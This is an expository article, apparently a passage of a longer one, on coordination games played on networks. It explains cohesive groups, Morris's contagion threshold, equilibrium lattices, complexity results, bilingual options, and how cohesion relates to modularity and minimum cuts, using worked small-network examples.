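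Even with so few neighbours, it is harder to find coexistence that survives a change in payoffs. Linial and Louis cite a theorem by Chvátal that, in networks where every player has three or four neighbours, it is NP-hard to decide whether the players can be split into two groups so that each has at most one neighbour in the other group. In such networks, this condition holds exactly when both groups are 2/3-cohesive. There is a fast way to decide whether coexistence is possible at q = 1/2, but no known fast way to decide whether a single split, like that of the two triangles, is stable at every threshold from 1/3 to 2/3.

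The problem is harder still when some players are committed to a side in advance. *The Satisfactory Partition Problem* (2020) shows that this version is W[1]-hard with respect to treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Under a standard assumption, any algorithm for it must slow down steeply as treewidth rises, because its running time grows with ever higher powers of the network's size.

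These results all concern the worst networks of each kind, and typical ones can be much easier. Linial and Louis ran a simple search on random regular networks with 30 to 10,000 players and between 4 and 50 neighbours each. The search splits the players into two groups and repeatedly moves a player who has more than half of their neighbours in the other group. To keep everyone from ending up in the same group, it moves a random player out of any group that becomes too large. It found an internal partition every time, in fewer than five steps per player.

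### How stable configurations are ordered

One configuration is lower than another if everyone who uses action 1 in the first also uses it in the second. Consensus on 0 is the lowest configuration and consensus on 1 is the highest. Many pairs are not comparable, such as the two forms of coexistence in the two-triangle network.

The stable configurations form a lattice, meaning that any two of them have a highest stable configuration below both and a lowest one above both. This holds in all supermodular games, in which a player has more reason to choose the higher action when others do so. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) shows how to construct these two configurations. For the lower one, only the players who use action 1 in both original configurations start with it, and players can switch only from 1 to 0. For the upper one, everyone who uses action 1 in either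 original configuration starts with it, and players can switch only from 0 to 1.

Neary's example has six players and a threshold of 0.6. A central player is joined to three arms, one with a single player and two with two players in a line. The four stable configurations are the two consensuses and the two in which everyone uses action 1 except the players on one of the two-player arms.

Only the centre and the short arm use action 1 in both coexistence configurations. If they are the only players using it, just a third of the centre's neighbours use action 1, so the centre switches to action 0, and then the short arm does too. The highest stable configuration below both is therefore consensus on 0. Every player uses action 1 in at least one of the two configurations, so the lowest stable configuration above both is consensus on 1. This process of switching to action 0 is the peeling algorithm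 with p = q, and it is needed because the intersection of two cohesive groups may not be cohesive.

The lattice therefore helps little in the search for coexistence. The two elements that are easy to find, the lowest and the highest, are both consensus, and combining two known cases of coexistence may produce consensus.

The order is more useful for predicting where play can go. Neary proves that if players start from any configuration and make all the downward switches they want, then all the upward ones, they reach the lowest stable configuration that any sequence of one-at-a-time best responses can reach. Making the upward switches first leads to the highest. In the two-triangle network at q = 0.4, with only A starting on action 1, the lowest is consensus on 0 and the highest is coexistence, so no sequence of best responses can lead to consensus on 1.

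The range between these two outcomes never widens as players respond, even if several respond at once. In the cycle where A and B take turns using action 1 forever, the range stays the same and the second triangle never adopts action 1. Players may not be able to reach every stable configuration inside a range. In Neary's network, one starting point has all four stable configurations in its range, but players can reach only three of them.

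### Equilibria in which players randomise

In a mixed equilibrium, players may choose their action at random, with probabilities that make every action they use a best response. If all players have the same threshold q, such an equilibrium exists on every network. When everyone uses action 1 with probability q, each player expects a share q of their neighbours to use it and is therefore indifferent between the two actions. In the stag hunt, this means everyone hunts stag with probability 3/4. Both actions then appear even in a complete network, but players who see what their neighbours have actually done will often want to switch.

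*The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies a broader class of games, in which each link has its own payoff table and the two players on it always receive the same amount. Some links may reward matching on 1, others matching on 0, and others choosing different actions, so consensus need not be stable. Cai and Daskalakis (2011) showed that finding a pure equilibrium of such a game is PLS-complete. PLS is the class of problems solvable by making one improvement after another, although the number of improvements may be enormous.

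Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete when either a pure or a mixed one will do. This problem is no harder than finding a pure equilibrium, since every pure equilibrium also counts as a mixed one. CLS contains the problems that belong both to PLS and to PPAD, the class associated with finding equilibria in general games, and computer scientists take CLS-completeness as strong evidence that no fast method exists. The game with a common threshold remains easy because consensus is an equilibrium there. The result also does not cover the search for coexistence, which requires an equilibrium of a particular form.

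### When some players want to differ

So far, all players have wanted to match their neighbours. If some prefer to differ, a stable configuration may not exist. The smallest example is matching pennies, where one of two neighbours wants to match and the other wants to differ, so one of them always gains by switching.

Cohesion can guarantee a stable configuration in games that might otherwise lack one. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) divides the players into coordinating ones, who choose action 1 when at least a share q of their neighbours use it, and anti-coordinating ones, who choose it when at most a share q do. If the coordinating players form a q-cohesive group, there is a stable configuration in which they all use action 1, because each has enough neighbours in the group whatever the other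 players do. With their actions fixed, the game among the remaining players has a potential function, so those players can also reach a stable configuration. If the coordinating players are (1 − q)-cohesive, the same argument works for action 0.

Suppose q = 0.4 and F in the two-triangle network wants to differ from its neighbours. The other five players have cohesion 1/2, because E has one of its two neighbours in the group. That cohesion is enough for action 1 but not for action 0. If A to E play action 1 and F plays action 0, nobody gains by switching.

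Yet the players may never get there. Suppose A, B and C, the first triangle, use action 0. They will keep it because at most one of C's three neighbours can use action 1. Suppose D and E also use action 0 and F uses action 1. Half of E's neighbours now use action 1, so E switches to it, and D follows. F then switches to 0 to differ from them. Now only one of D's three neighbours uses action 1, so D returns to 0, E follows, and F goes back to 1. No choice of actions by D, E and F is stable while the first triangle uses action 0, so they keep switching forever.

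Arditti and colleagues rule this out with a further condition called indecomposability. However the coordinating players are divided between the two actions, at least one of them must want to switch, even if every anti-coordinating player chooses that player's current action. The example fails this condition because A, B and C can keep playing action 0 while D and E keep playing action 1, provided F also plays 1. When the set of coordinating players is cohesive and indecomposable, some sequence of best responses leads from any starting point to a stable configuration in which they all choose the same action.

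A person may also want to match some neighbours and differ from others. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) models this with positive and negative links, which may differ in the two directions. It considers a group of two camps, with positive links within each camp and negative links between them. Swapping the names of the two actions in one camp makes all these links positive, so the reasoning about cohesion applies again. If players have no bias towards either action and each member has at least half of their total link weight inside the group, the camps can hold opposite actions whatever outsiders do. The whole network then has a stable configuration as long as the outsiders can also settle. They may be unable to if, for example, three of them form a ring and each wants only to differ from the next.

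A single small group that cannot settle is enough to rule out a stable configuration. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, place conformists, rebels and stubborn players at random on a sparse random network. As the network grows, the probability that a stable configuration exists falls to zero, because a large network almost certainly contains a rebel with three neighbours: a conformist who has no other neighbour, and two stubborn players whose opposite actions cancel out. The rebel and the conformist then play matching pennies, so one of them always wants to switch.

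Both actions can still survive elsewhere in the network if it contains a q-cohesive group of coordinating players who all play action 1 and a separate (1 − q)-cohesive group who all play action 0. Each group keeps its action however often the players around it switch.

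## The contagion threshold: when one action spreads to everyone

A cohesive group can keep its action while its neighbours use the other one, so it can also stop a new action from spreading. Whether action 1 spreads from a few players to everyone else therefore depends on how cohesive the groups among the remaining players are.

Suppose a starting group S uses action 1 and everyone else uses action 0. For now, the members of S are committed: they keep action 1 whatever happens. Any other player switches to action 1 once at least a share q of their neighbours use it. A player with exactly that share is indifferent between the two actions and, as in Morris's model, adopts action 1.

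### Spread from a given group

Action 1 cannot reach everyone if even one group outside S has cohesion above 1 − q. While all members of that group use action 0, more than a share 1 − q of each member's neighbours use action 0. Less than a share q therefore use action 1, which is too few for any member to be the first to switch.

If no such group exists, action 1 reaches everyone. We can show this by repeatedly deleting, from the set of players outside S, anyone who has at most a share 1 − q of their neighbours among those left. At least a share q of that player's neighbours are then in S or already deleted, so each deletion corresponds to a switch to action 1. If the deletions stopped before everyone was removed, each remaining player would have more than a share 1 − q of their neighbours among the others left. The remaining players would then form a group with cohesion above 1 − q, contradicting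 the assumption that none exists. Action 1 therefore spreads from S to everyone exactly when no group outside S has cohesion above 1 − q. Higgins and Sabarwal (2023), in *Control and spread of contagion in networks with global effects*, credit this condition to a 2008 textbook by Jackson, who adapted Morris's theory to finite networks.

Let S be the first triangle of the running example. Outside it, the second triangle has cohesion 2/3, the pair E and F has 1/2, and either pair containing D has 1/3. The highest is 2/3, so action 1 reaches everyone only if 1 − q is at least 2/3, which means q is at most 1/3. At q = 0.4, D has too few neighbours playing action 1 to switch, and the spread stops at the bridge. The starters' position matters as well as their number, since A and F alone, one committed player in each triangle, would convert the whole network at any q up to 1/2.

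Checking every group outside S is impractical in a large network, because the number of groups doubles with each additional player. Higgins and Sabarwal instead track which players switch to action 1 in each round. At least one player switches in each round until the spread stops, so the number of rounds is at most the number of players outside S. To find the highest threshold at which S converts everyone, they let action 1 spread until it stops, lower q just enough for another player to switch, and repeat. For the first triangle, this again gives 1/3.

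### From finite to infinite networks

To gauge how receptive a network is as a whole, Morris asks whether action 1 would spread to everyone from at least one small group, rather than from a particular group. To make "small" precise, he assumes infinitely many players and a finite starting group. He also assumes that links run both ways, that a chain of links joins any two players, and that no player has more than a fixed number M of neighbours. The contagion threshold of such a network is the largest q at which action 1 can spread by best responses from some finite group to the whole population.

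This definition is not useful in a finite network, where the starting group could include everybody. In *Strategic diffusion in networks through contagion*, Opolot and Azomahou instead require the action to spread from any group made up of one player and everyone within two steps. The question is interesting only if that group is small compared with the network. In the two triangles, for example, everyone is within two steps of C.

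On an infinite network, the starters do not need to be committed. If action 1 can spread from committed starters, it eventually reaches all their neighbours. The group using action 1 is then larger but still finite. The original starters now match all their neighbours, and everyone else in the group had at least a share q of neighbours on action 1 when they joined. Nobody in the group wants to drop action 1, so it spreads from there without any commitment.

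Morris also shows that, for any q other than the contagion threshold itself, the timing of switches does not affect whether the action spreads to everyone. Players can revise together or one at a time, as long as they switch only to best responses and nobody waits forever.

### Two ways to calculate the threshold

Morris's first characterisation uses cohesion to define the contagion threshold as the smallest p such that every group that omits only finitely many players contains an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive subgroup. At this p, whichever finite group starts playing the action, the remaining players include an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive group.

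If q is above this p, the remaining group has cohesion of at least 1 − p, which is more than 1 − q, so it blocks the spread just as in a finite network. Conversely, if q is above the contagion threshold, action 1 cannot spread from any finite group to everyone. Whichever finite group starts, a share greater than 1 − q of each unreached player's neighbours are also unreached. There must be infinitely many unreached players, since otherwise adding them to the starting group would give a finite group that spreads action 1 to everyone. Because nobody has more than M neighbours, only finitely many shares are possible, so for q just above the contagion threshold, any share above 1 − q must be at least one minus the threshold.

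The second characterisation numbers the players 1, 2, 3 and so on. The contagion threshold is the largest p for which some numbering gives every player, from some point on, at least a share p of neighbours with lower numbers. If such a numbering exists and q is at most p, action 1 spreads once the first few players start on it, because each later player has enough neighbours on action 1 when their turn comes. Conversely, if action 1 can spread from a finite group, the order in which players adopt it gives such a numbering.

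A cohesive group that survives every finite start gives an upper limit on the threshold, and a good numbering gives a lower limit. In a connected network, the threshold is also at least 1/M, where M is the largest number of neighbours anyone has. This is because someone outside the group using action 1 always has a neighbour inside it, and that neighbour makes up at least 1/M of their neighbours.

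### Why the threshold never exceeds one half

No network of this kind has a contagion threshold above 1/2. Morris proves this by counting mixed links, which join a user of action 1 to a user of action 0. A finite starting group has at most M mixed links per member, so the total number is finite.

Suppose q is above 1/2 and action 1 spreads from a finite group of starters, with players adopting it one at a time. Each new adopter has more neighbours on action 1 than on action 0. When a player switches, their links to neighbours on action 1 stop being mixed (joining players on different actions), and their links to neighbours on action 0 become mixed. The number of mixed links therefore falls by at least one with each adoption. It cannot fall below zero, so the spread must end after finitely many adoptions. For example, if everyone has four neighbours, ten starters can convert at most 40 other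 players.

An action can therefore spread from a finite group only if its switching threshold is at most 1/2, so the other action must not be risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, the threshold for switching to stag is q = 0.75, so no finite group of stag hunters can convert an infinite population of hare hunters, even though everyone would be better off if all hunted stag. Hare hunting can spread, because a stag hunter switches to hare once a quarter of their neighbours hunt hare. On an infinite line, two adjacent hare hunters eventually convert everyone.

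The counting argument works only if each link matters equally to both players. Suppose players 1, 2, 3 and so on stand in a line, and everyone after the first puts 90 per cent of their weight on the player before them and 10 per cent on the player after. If players 1 and 2 start on action 1, it spreads down the line for any q up to 0.9. Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, note that when weights can differ in this way, an action can spread in some network whenever matching on it is a strict equilibrium. Stag and hare both meet this condition, so either can spread in some network.

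### Lines, grids, regions and hierarchies

On an endless line, a player with one neighbour on action 1 switches to it if q is at most 1/2. If two adjacent players start on action 1 and everyone revises at once, two more players switch each round. If q is above 1/2, a player switches only after both neighbours have, so the group never grows. The line's contagion threshold is therefore 1/2, the highest possible for any network.

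On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, the group of all players on or above a horizontal line has cohesion 3/4, because players in the lowest row have one neighbour outside the group and everyone else has none. One can draw such a line above any finite starting group, so the threshold is at most 1/4. The general lower limit is also 1/4, so the threshold is exactly 1/4. Finite groups on this grid have cohesion of at most 1/2, so only an infinite group can block the spread when q is between 1/4 and 1/2. In an earlier version of the paper, Morris points out that two adjacent rows are enough, since each member has three of their four neighbours in those rows.

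The same reasoning gives a threshold of 1/(2m) on a grid with m dimensions, where each player has 2m neighbours. Contagion therefore becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows, but having more neighbours does not always make it harder. If the players on the square grid also interact with their four diagonal neighbours, the threshold rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

The half-plane again gives an upper limit. A player in its lowest row now has eight neighbours, three of them outside, so the group has cohesion 5/8 and the threshold is at most 3/8. The lower limit comes from numbering the players by their distance from some central point. A line through a distant player, at right angles to the direction of the centre, contains at most two of the eight neighbours, and the rest divide equally between its two sides. At least three are therefore on the centre's side, and if the player is far enough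 out, all of these are closer to the centre and have lower numbers.

Widening the neighbourhood raises the threshold further. If everyone interacts with all players up to two steps away in each direction, diagonals included, the threshold is 5/12, and with three steps it is 7/16. The threshold approaches 1/2 as the radius grows. With the first payoffs in the running example, where q = 0.4, action 1 cannot spread from a finite group when players have eight neighbours, but it can when they have 24.

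In one of Morris's other two examples, the population is a line of regions with m players each. Each player interacts with everyone else in their own region and with one player in each adjacent region. In the other example, the population is a hierarchy in which everyone has m subordinates and everyone below the top has one superior.

| Network | Neighbours per player | Group that blocks the spread | Contagion threshold |
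|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | Everyone beyond some point | 1/2 |
| Square grid | 4 | A half-plane | 1/4 |
| Grid in m dimensions | 2m | Everyone on one side of a plane | 1/(2m) |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | A half-plane | 3/8 |
| Plane, up to two steps each way | 24 | A half-plane | 5/12 |
| Regions of m players | m + 1 | All regions beyond some point | 1/(m + 1) |
| Hierarchy | m + 1 (m at the top) | One player and everyone below them | 1/(m + 1) |

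In the last two networks, each member of the blocking group has at most one neighbour outside it, so the group's cohesion is m/(m + 1). Larger regions and larger teams of subordinates make these groups more cohesive, which makes it harder for an action to spread.

### Slow growth and uniformity

Two properties explain why some of these thresholds are close to 1/2 and others are not. The first is low neighbour growth, which means that the number of players within n steps of any finite group grows more slowly than any exponential function of n. On a grid this number grows like a power of n, but in a hierarchy it grows exponentially, since the count from the top is 1 + m + m² and so on. Growth tends to be low when people's neighbours are often neighbours of one another.

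The second property is uniformity. A network is δ-uniform if its players can be numbered, in order of distance from some finite starting group, so that the share of a player's neighbours with lower numbers differs by at most δ between any two players far enough out. Morris proves that a network with low neighbour growth and δ-uniformity has a contagion threshold of at least 1/2 − δ.

The proof works by counting the links between successive layers of players. Suppose that every player far from the starting group has the same share α of their links pointing back towards it, and that α is less than 1/2. Each layer then has at least (1 − α)/α times as many links going outwards as coming in. In a hierarchy where everyone has two subordinates, α is 1/3 and the factor is 2, so each level has twice as many players as the one above. Low neighbour growth rules out this kind of exponential growth, so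 α cannot be below 1/2. If the shares vary by up to δ, the lowest is at least 1/2 − δ.

Neither slow growth nor uniformity is enough alone. The hierarchy is perfectly uniform, since everyone below the top has exactly one neighbour with a lower number, but it grows exponentially and its threshold is only 1/(m + 1). The square grid grows slowly but is not uniform enough. The players n steps from a central point form a diamond. Those along its sides have two of their four neighbours closer to the centre, but those at its corners have only one, which limits the threshold to 1/4.

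Morris's intuition is that contagion has to be slow. When an action reaches many new people quickly, those people tend to have few links to one another, so the next people have too few neighbours who have adopted the action to adopt it themselves. Fast growth does help a disease spread, because a single contact may be enough to pass it on.

In real networks, how fast the number of people within n steps of someone grows with n depends on which links one counts. Morris cites a 1961 study of junior high school pupils by Rapoport and Horvath, in which this number grew fast through seventh and eighth best friends and much more slowly through best and second-best friends. It also seems to grow fast in acquaintance networks. In Milgram's 1967 experiment, the median distance between two random Americans was five steps. If 200 million people stood in a circle and each knew only the nearest 250 on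 either side, the median would be 200,000.

Fast growth does not by itself prevent contagion. Morris places players on a line where each interacts with everyone up to r steps away, and adds the links of a hierarchy with m subordinates. The number of players within reach grows exponentially, but the threshold is at least r/(2r + m + 1). With r = 100 and m = 5, this lower bound is about 0.485. A few long links can produce nearly all the growth while most of each player's neighbours are still local, and the action spreads along the line through these local neighbours.

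### Coexistence when contagion fails

Morris also proves that if a network has low neighbour growth and contagion threshold ξ, both actions can coexist for every q from ξ to 1 − ξ.

Low growth guarantees that the network contains a finite group with cohesion of at least 1/2. If q is between ξ and 1/2 and everyone in this group uses action 1, the group is cohesive enough to keep using it. The first characterisation of the threshold implies that the players outside this group include an infinite (1 − q)-cohesive group, which can keep action 0. The switching process described earlier then determines the actions of the remaining players. For q between 1/2 and 1 − ξ, the same argument works with the two actions exchanged.

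On the square grid, the range runs from 1/4 to 3/4. At q = 0.4, four players in a small square can use action 1 while everybody else uses action 0, because each of the four has half of their neighbours in the square and nobody outside has more than a quarter there. On the line, the range is the single value 1/2, as for a ring. The range always includes q = 1/2, so an infinite network with low neighbour growth allows coexistence at that value, whatever its contagion threshold. Finite networks don't always allow this, as complete networks show.

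The growth condition is sufficient but not necessary. A hierarchy in which each player has two subordinates grows exponentially, and it contains no finite group with cohesion 1/2, because the lowest members of any finite group have two of their three neighbours outside it. The two actions can still coexist for any threshold from 1/3 to 2/3. For example, a player at least two levels below the top and everyone under them can use action 1 while everyone else uses action 0. Only the link between that player and their superior connects people using different actions, and each of the two shares an action with two thirds of their neighbours.

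### Random starting points

So far, the starters have been a finite group in one part of an infinite network. Suppose instead that each player starts on action 1 with some small probability, independently of the others. There are then infinitely many starters, spread all over the network.

If the same local pattern of links repeats endlessly, as on a grid, this makes contagion at least as easy. Any finite group from which action 1 would spread has infinitely many copies, and with probability one every member of at least one copy starts on action 1.

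How much easier contagion gets depends on whether the groups that block it are finite. In the network of regions, two adjacent regions form a finite group with cohesion m/(m + 1). In at least one such pair, all members start on action 0, and they never switch if q is above 1/(m + 1). The threshold is therefore the same as before.

On the square grid, by contrast, only infinite groups can block the spread when q is between 1/4 and 1/2. An entire half-plane or pair of rows would have to start on action 0, which has probability zero. Morris reports that a result by Lee and Valentinyi for large finite grids suggests a threshold of 1/2 for random starts, compared with 1/4 when the action starts in a finite group.

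The way a large square of players on action 1 grows shows why. At q = 0.4, a player just outside a flat side has only one neighbour in four on action 1 and doesn't switch, so a square on its own doesn't grow. But some small squares of four players also start on action 1 by chance, and they keep it. Where one of these touches the row just outside the large square, the next player along has two neighbours on action 1 and switches, then the next, until the row is full. A longer side is more likely to have such a small square beside it, so a large enough square will probably keep growing forever.

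This weakens the claim that the risk-dominant action has difficulty spreading on a grid. Whether it has difficulty depends on whether adoption begins in one place or in many. Spread from random starting points does not require players to make mistakes later, and it follows different rules from spread driven by continuing mistakes.

### Unequal thresholds and the pull of the crowd

People rarely all have the same threshold, but the finite spreading condition extends easily to individual thresholds q_i. Action 1 reaches everyone unless there is a group outside S in which each member i has more than a share 1 − q_i of their neighbours. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) reduces the general case to one with a common requirement. If player i needs k_i neighbours on action 1, dividing the weights on i's links by k_i means that everyone needs a total weight of 1. Equilibria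 can then be found by repeatedly removing players whose remaining links have a total weight below 1.

Some players in this model have a negative requirement and use action 1 whatever their neighbours do. They replace the committed starters, so players' preferences determine who starts. Langtry and colleagues prove that if everyone begins on action 0 and then best-responds, play ends in the stable configuration with the fewest users of action 1.

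Suppose A in the two-triangle network always uses action 1 and everyone else has a threshold of 0.4. B joins, then C, but D does not, and the spread stops. If D's threshold is 0.3 instead, D joins too, and E and F follow. If the thresholds of E and F are lowered to 0.3 while D's stays at 0.4, the action still spreads only to B and C. Average thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how far an action will spread.

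Small changes have equally uneven effects. In an eight-player example from Langtry and colleagues, reducing the weight of one link from 2 to 1 does not change the stable configuration with the most users of action 1, but reducing it further to 0.98 makes three players abandon action 1. Because each player either switches completely or not at all, a disturbance either stops or continues at full strength, rather than fading with distance.

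Higgins and Sabarwal add a global effect to the payoffs, so that players also respond to how popular an action is among non-neighbours. In the version they simulate, a player adopts action 1 once the share of neighbours using it reaches q(1 − αp), where p is the share of non-neighbours using it and α measures how much the player cares about that share. Cohesion then no longer determines the outcome. With q = 0.4 and α = 0.2, for example, the first triangle converts the second. Both of D's non-neighbours, A and B, use action 1, so D's threshold falls to 0.32. One third of D's neighbours use action 1, which is enough for D to adopt it.

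Higgins and Sabarwal ran almost 1.8 million simulations on networks of 1,000 players in which newcomers tend to link to players who already have many links. When each newcomer had five or ten links and α was 1, starting with a random 40 per cent of the players was enough to convert everyone, however high q was. In most cases, enlarging the starting group by only six or seven percentage points changed the outcome from almost no spread to complete spread. More links per newcomer made spreading harder, because a given starting group then converted a smaller fraction of its neighbours.

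### Using both actions at a cost

A player at the boundary between two actions might take on the extra effort of using both, as people do when they learn a second language or install two messaging apps. Oyama and Takahashi study this bilingual option. In their example, two users of action A earn 11 each when they interact, and two users of action B earn 10 each. When a user of A interacts with a user of B, the user of A earns nothing and the user of B earns 3. Everyone earns more if all players use A, but B is risk-dominant. The switching threshold for A is 10/18, so without the bilingual option A cannot spread from a finite group in any network.

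Bilingual players earn 11 with a neighbour who uses A or both actions and 10 with a neighbour who uses only B, minus a cost e per neighbour. In one example, e is 0.4 and a few players on an endless line use A while everyone else uses B. A player with one neighbour in each group earns 11 from A, 13 from B and 20.2 from using both, so this player becomes bilingual. The next player along now has one bilingual neighbour and one who uses B, and also becomes bilingual, because using both yields 20.2, compared with 20 from B. The first bilingual player then has one neighbour who uses A and one who is bilingual, so dropping B raises that player's payoff from 21.2 to 22. As these steps repeat, A spreads along the line, with players becoming bilingual before they switch to A alone.

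On this line the process works only if e is below 0.5. Oyama and Takahashi find the limits for all networks. With these payoffs, A can spread in some network if e is below 40/19 (about 2.1), and B can spread in some network if e is above 5/3. Between 5/3 and 40/19, both actions can spread, but in different networks. With only two actions, by contrast, only one can spread from a finite group, except in the tie at q = 1/2.

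Networks with the same contagion threshold can also respond differently to the bilingual option. A hierarchy in which each player has two subordinates and a ladder, which is a line of regions with two players each, both have a threshold of 1/3. Suppose a match on A pays 6, a match on B pays 5, and when the two meet, the user of A earns nothing and the user of B earns 3. The switching threshold for B is then 3/8, which is above 1/3, so B cannot spread from a finite group in either network. If players can use both actions at a cost of 1.5 per neighbour, B spreads on the ladder but not in the hierarchy.

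The difference is whether the newly bilingual players are linked to each other. On the ladder, the two players on the next rung each have one neighbour on B and two on A, and both become bilingual. Because they are neighbours, each now has one neighbour on B, one bilingual neighbour and one on A, and B becomes the best response. In the hierarchy, the subordinates of a B user also become bilingual, but they are not linked to one another. Their own subordinates keep using A, and the spread stops.

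With two actions, cohesion measures only how many neighbours a player has inside a group, but how the players at the boundary are linked also matters once there is a third action.

### The same condition in games of incomplete information

The mathematics of contagion also describes people who are unsure what others know. *Interaction Games* (Morris 1997) gives an example with two investors, Row and Column. Investing costs 2 and returns 3 if both invest and conditions suit the investor, so it is worthwhile only if the other is at least two-thirds likely to invest. Conditions always suit Column, and they suit Row unless Row's signal, a whole number, is 0. Column sees either the same number or the one below it, with equal probability. Row doesn't invest after seeing 0. If Column sees 0, Row is equally likely to have seen 0 or 1, so Column doesn't invest either. If Row sees 1, Column is then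 at most half likely to invest, so Row doesn't invest, and the same reasoning continues through all the numbers. Nobody ever invests, even if a signal of 0 is very unlikely. This becomes a network game if each signal that either investor might see is a player, linked to the two signals the other investor might have seen. The players form a ring in which one never invests, and refusal spreads round it just as action 1 spreads along a line. The probability that an investor gives to the other's signals corresponds to a share of neighbours. A p-cohesive group corresponds to an event that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it occurs, which Monderer and Samet had earlier called evident p-belief. Some investors would keep investing only if the signals other than Row's 0 contained a group with cohesion of at least 2/3, but no group smaller than the whole ring has cohesion above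 1/2.

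## Cohesive sets compared with modularity and other measures of community

People who study real networks usually look for communities, groups with many links inside and few to the rest of the network, rather than cohesive groups in Morris's sense. The best-known score for a division into communities is modularity. Banisch and Olbrich expect opposing opinions to last in networks of sufficiently high modularity, but they prove their result using cohesion, and they ask for a mathematical account of how the two relate. A partial answer is that any split on which two actions can coexist has a modularity of at least zero, but a split with high modularity may not be stable at any threshold.

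### Scoring a partition

A partition puts every player in exactly one part. Its modularity is the share of links that fall inside the parts, minus the share that would fall there on average if the links were random but each player kept the same degree.

To find the expected share, imagine cutting each link in the middle. A network with m links then has 2m link ends, and a player of degree 3 has three of them. If a part has a share a of all link ends and one joins the ends at random, both ends of a link fall in that part with probability a². Modularity is therefore

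(links inside parts)/m − (sum of a² over all parts).

In the two-triangle network, six of the seven links are inside a triangle, and each triangle has 7 of the 14 link ends. The modularity is 6/7 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 5/14, or about 0.36, the highest of any partition of this network. Moving D into the first triangle lowers it to 0.12. Putting everyone in a single part gives 1 − 1 = 0 in any network. Finding the best partition of a large network is NP-hard, so analysts use methods that approximate it.

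### A condition on every player, or a score for the whole

Cohesion sets a condition on every member of a group, whereas modularity adds up links over the whole partition, so a good fit for most players can make up for a bad fit for one. Suppose two groups of ten, each a complete network, are joined by a single link. This division has modularity 0.49, and each group has cohesion 0.9. If we assign one player to the other group, where they have no links, modularity falls to 0.39, which is still higher than the best score in the two-triangle network. The cohesion of the enlarged group falls to 0, and the player switches back at any threshold.

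In the other direction there is a guarantee. Split a network into X and Y, let a be X's share of all link ends, and let e be the share of all link ends that belong to members of X and lead to other members of X. Substituting these into the formula gives a modularity of

2(e − a²).

Each member of X has at least a share c(X) of their neighbours in X, so e is at least c(X)·a, and the modularity is at least 2a(c(X) − a). By the same argument applied to Y, it is also at least 2(1 − a)(c(Y) − (1 − a)). Coexistence requires c(X) + c(Y) to be at least 1, so either c(X) is at least a or c(Y) is at least 1 − a. The modularity therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive if c(X) + c(Y) is more than 1. For the two triangles, this bound is 1/6, less than half the actual modularity of 5/14.

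### Stable configurations as local minimum cuts

McAlister compares the two ideas in the pure coordination game, where a match on any action gives a payoff of 1, a mismatch gives 0, and there may be more than two actions. Renaming the actions changes nobody's payoff, so only how the actions partition the players matters. An equilibrium partition corresponds to a stable configuration, meaning that no player has more neighbours in another part than in their own. With two actions, this is the game with q = 1/2.

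The potential W of this game is the number of links inside the parts. The other m − W links are cut, meaning that they join players in different parts. The cut total is taken over ordered pairs of players, so it counts each cut link twice and equals 2m − 2W. (One line of the paper has 2m − W, but the proof below it uses the correct factor.) For the two triangles, the total is 14 − 12 = 2 because the bridge is counted once from each end.

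A player who gains by switching therefore reduces the number of cut links, and a partition is an equilibrium when no single switch can reduce it. McAlister describes an equilibrium partition as a local version of a minimum cut, the partition that cuts the fewest links for a given number of parts. The number of parts must be fixed because putting every player in a single part cuts no links. A minimum cut is also an equilibrium partition unless one of its parts contains only one player. If a player in a larger part could gain by moving, the move would reduce the number of cut links and keep the same number of parts, so the original cut could not have been the minimum. This argument does not apply to a player alone in a part, who has no matches and gains by joining any neighbour, because that move removes a part.

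McAlister gives a geometric version for networks that can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. A boundary separates the users of two actions and crosses every link between them. When a player switches, the boundary moves to the other side of that player. The configuration is stable exactly when no such move makes the boundary cross fewer links. In the two-triangle network, the boundary crosses only the bridge, and moving it past C would make it cross C's links to A and B instead. McAlister compares the boundary to a rubber band stretched around a polyhedron. If the band slides off wherever one puts it, only consensus is stable.

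Minimum cuts, partitions of maximum modularity and equilibrium partitions often coincide, as they do for the two triangles. McAlister draws small networks in which a partition is of one kind but not another, and leaves one combination without a known example. All three differ in the following network of five players. R, S and T are neighbours of one another, U is a neighbour of R and S, and V is a neighbour of U only.

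| Criterion | Best partition | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cut into two parts | V alone, the rest together | It cuts one link |
| Maximum modularity | U and V, and R, S and T | 4/6 − (16 + 64)/144 = 1/9 |
| Equilibrium | Everyone together | Someone gains by moving in any other partition |

The partition with maximum modularity fails because U has two neighbours in the triangle and only one in its own part. Maximising modularity keeps U and V together because the triangle's many link ends raise the number of links expected inside any part that includes it, whereas the comparison for U counts only U's own neighbours.

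An equilibrium partition may also have less than the maximum modularity. Suppose three triangles stand in a row with one link between each adjacent pair. Putting the first two triangles on one action and the third on another is stable and has a modularity of 0.34, but treating each triangle as a separate part gives 0.48. Two actions are enough to separate all three if the middle triangle uses one and the outer triangles use the other. *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation* (McAlister and Fefferman, 2024) proves that when the users of one action form several unconnected pieces, giving each piece its own action leaves the partition in equilibrium.

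### Networks where everyone has the same degree

If all players have the same degree, a part's share of the link ends equals its share of the players. McAlister uses this to write modularity as

W/m − (sum of squared part sizes, as shares of all players).

Maximising modularity on such a network therefore means keeping links inside parts and keeping the parts small and similar in size. Players care only about keeping links inside parts, which they can do by looking at their neighbours. They would need to know the sizes of the parts throughout the network to work out how a move would change modularity.

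On a ring of 100 players, any division into runs of at least two adjacent players is an equilibrium partition. With k equal runs, the modularity is 1 − k/100 − 1/k. It is highest, at 0.8, with ten runs of ten, and is 0.48 with two runs of fifty. Nothing in the game favours ten runs over two, and the potential is higher with two because they cut fewer links.

On the ring of four, splitting the players into two neighbouring pairs keeps two of the four links within the pairs, so the modularity is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Putting everyone in one group also gives 0, and no other partition does better. McAlister calls such a network amodular. The two pairs are still an equilibrium partition, though all four players are indifferent.

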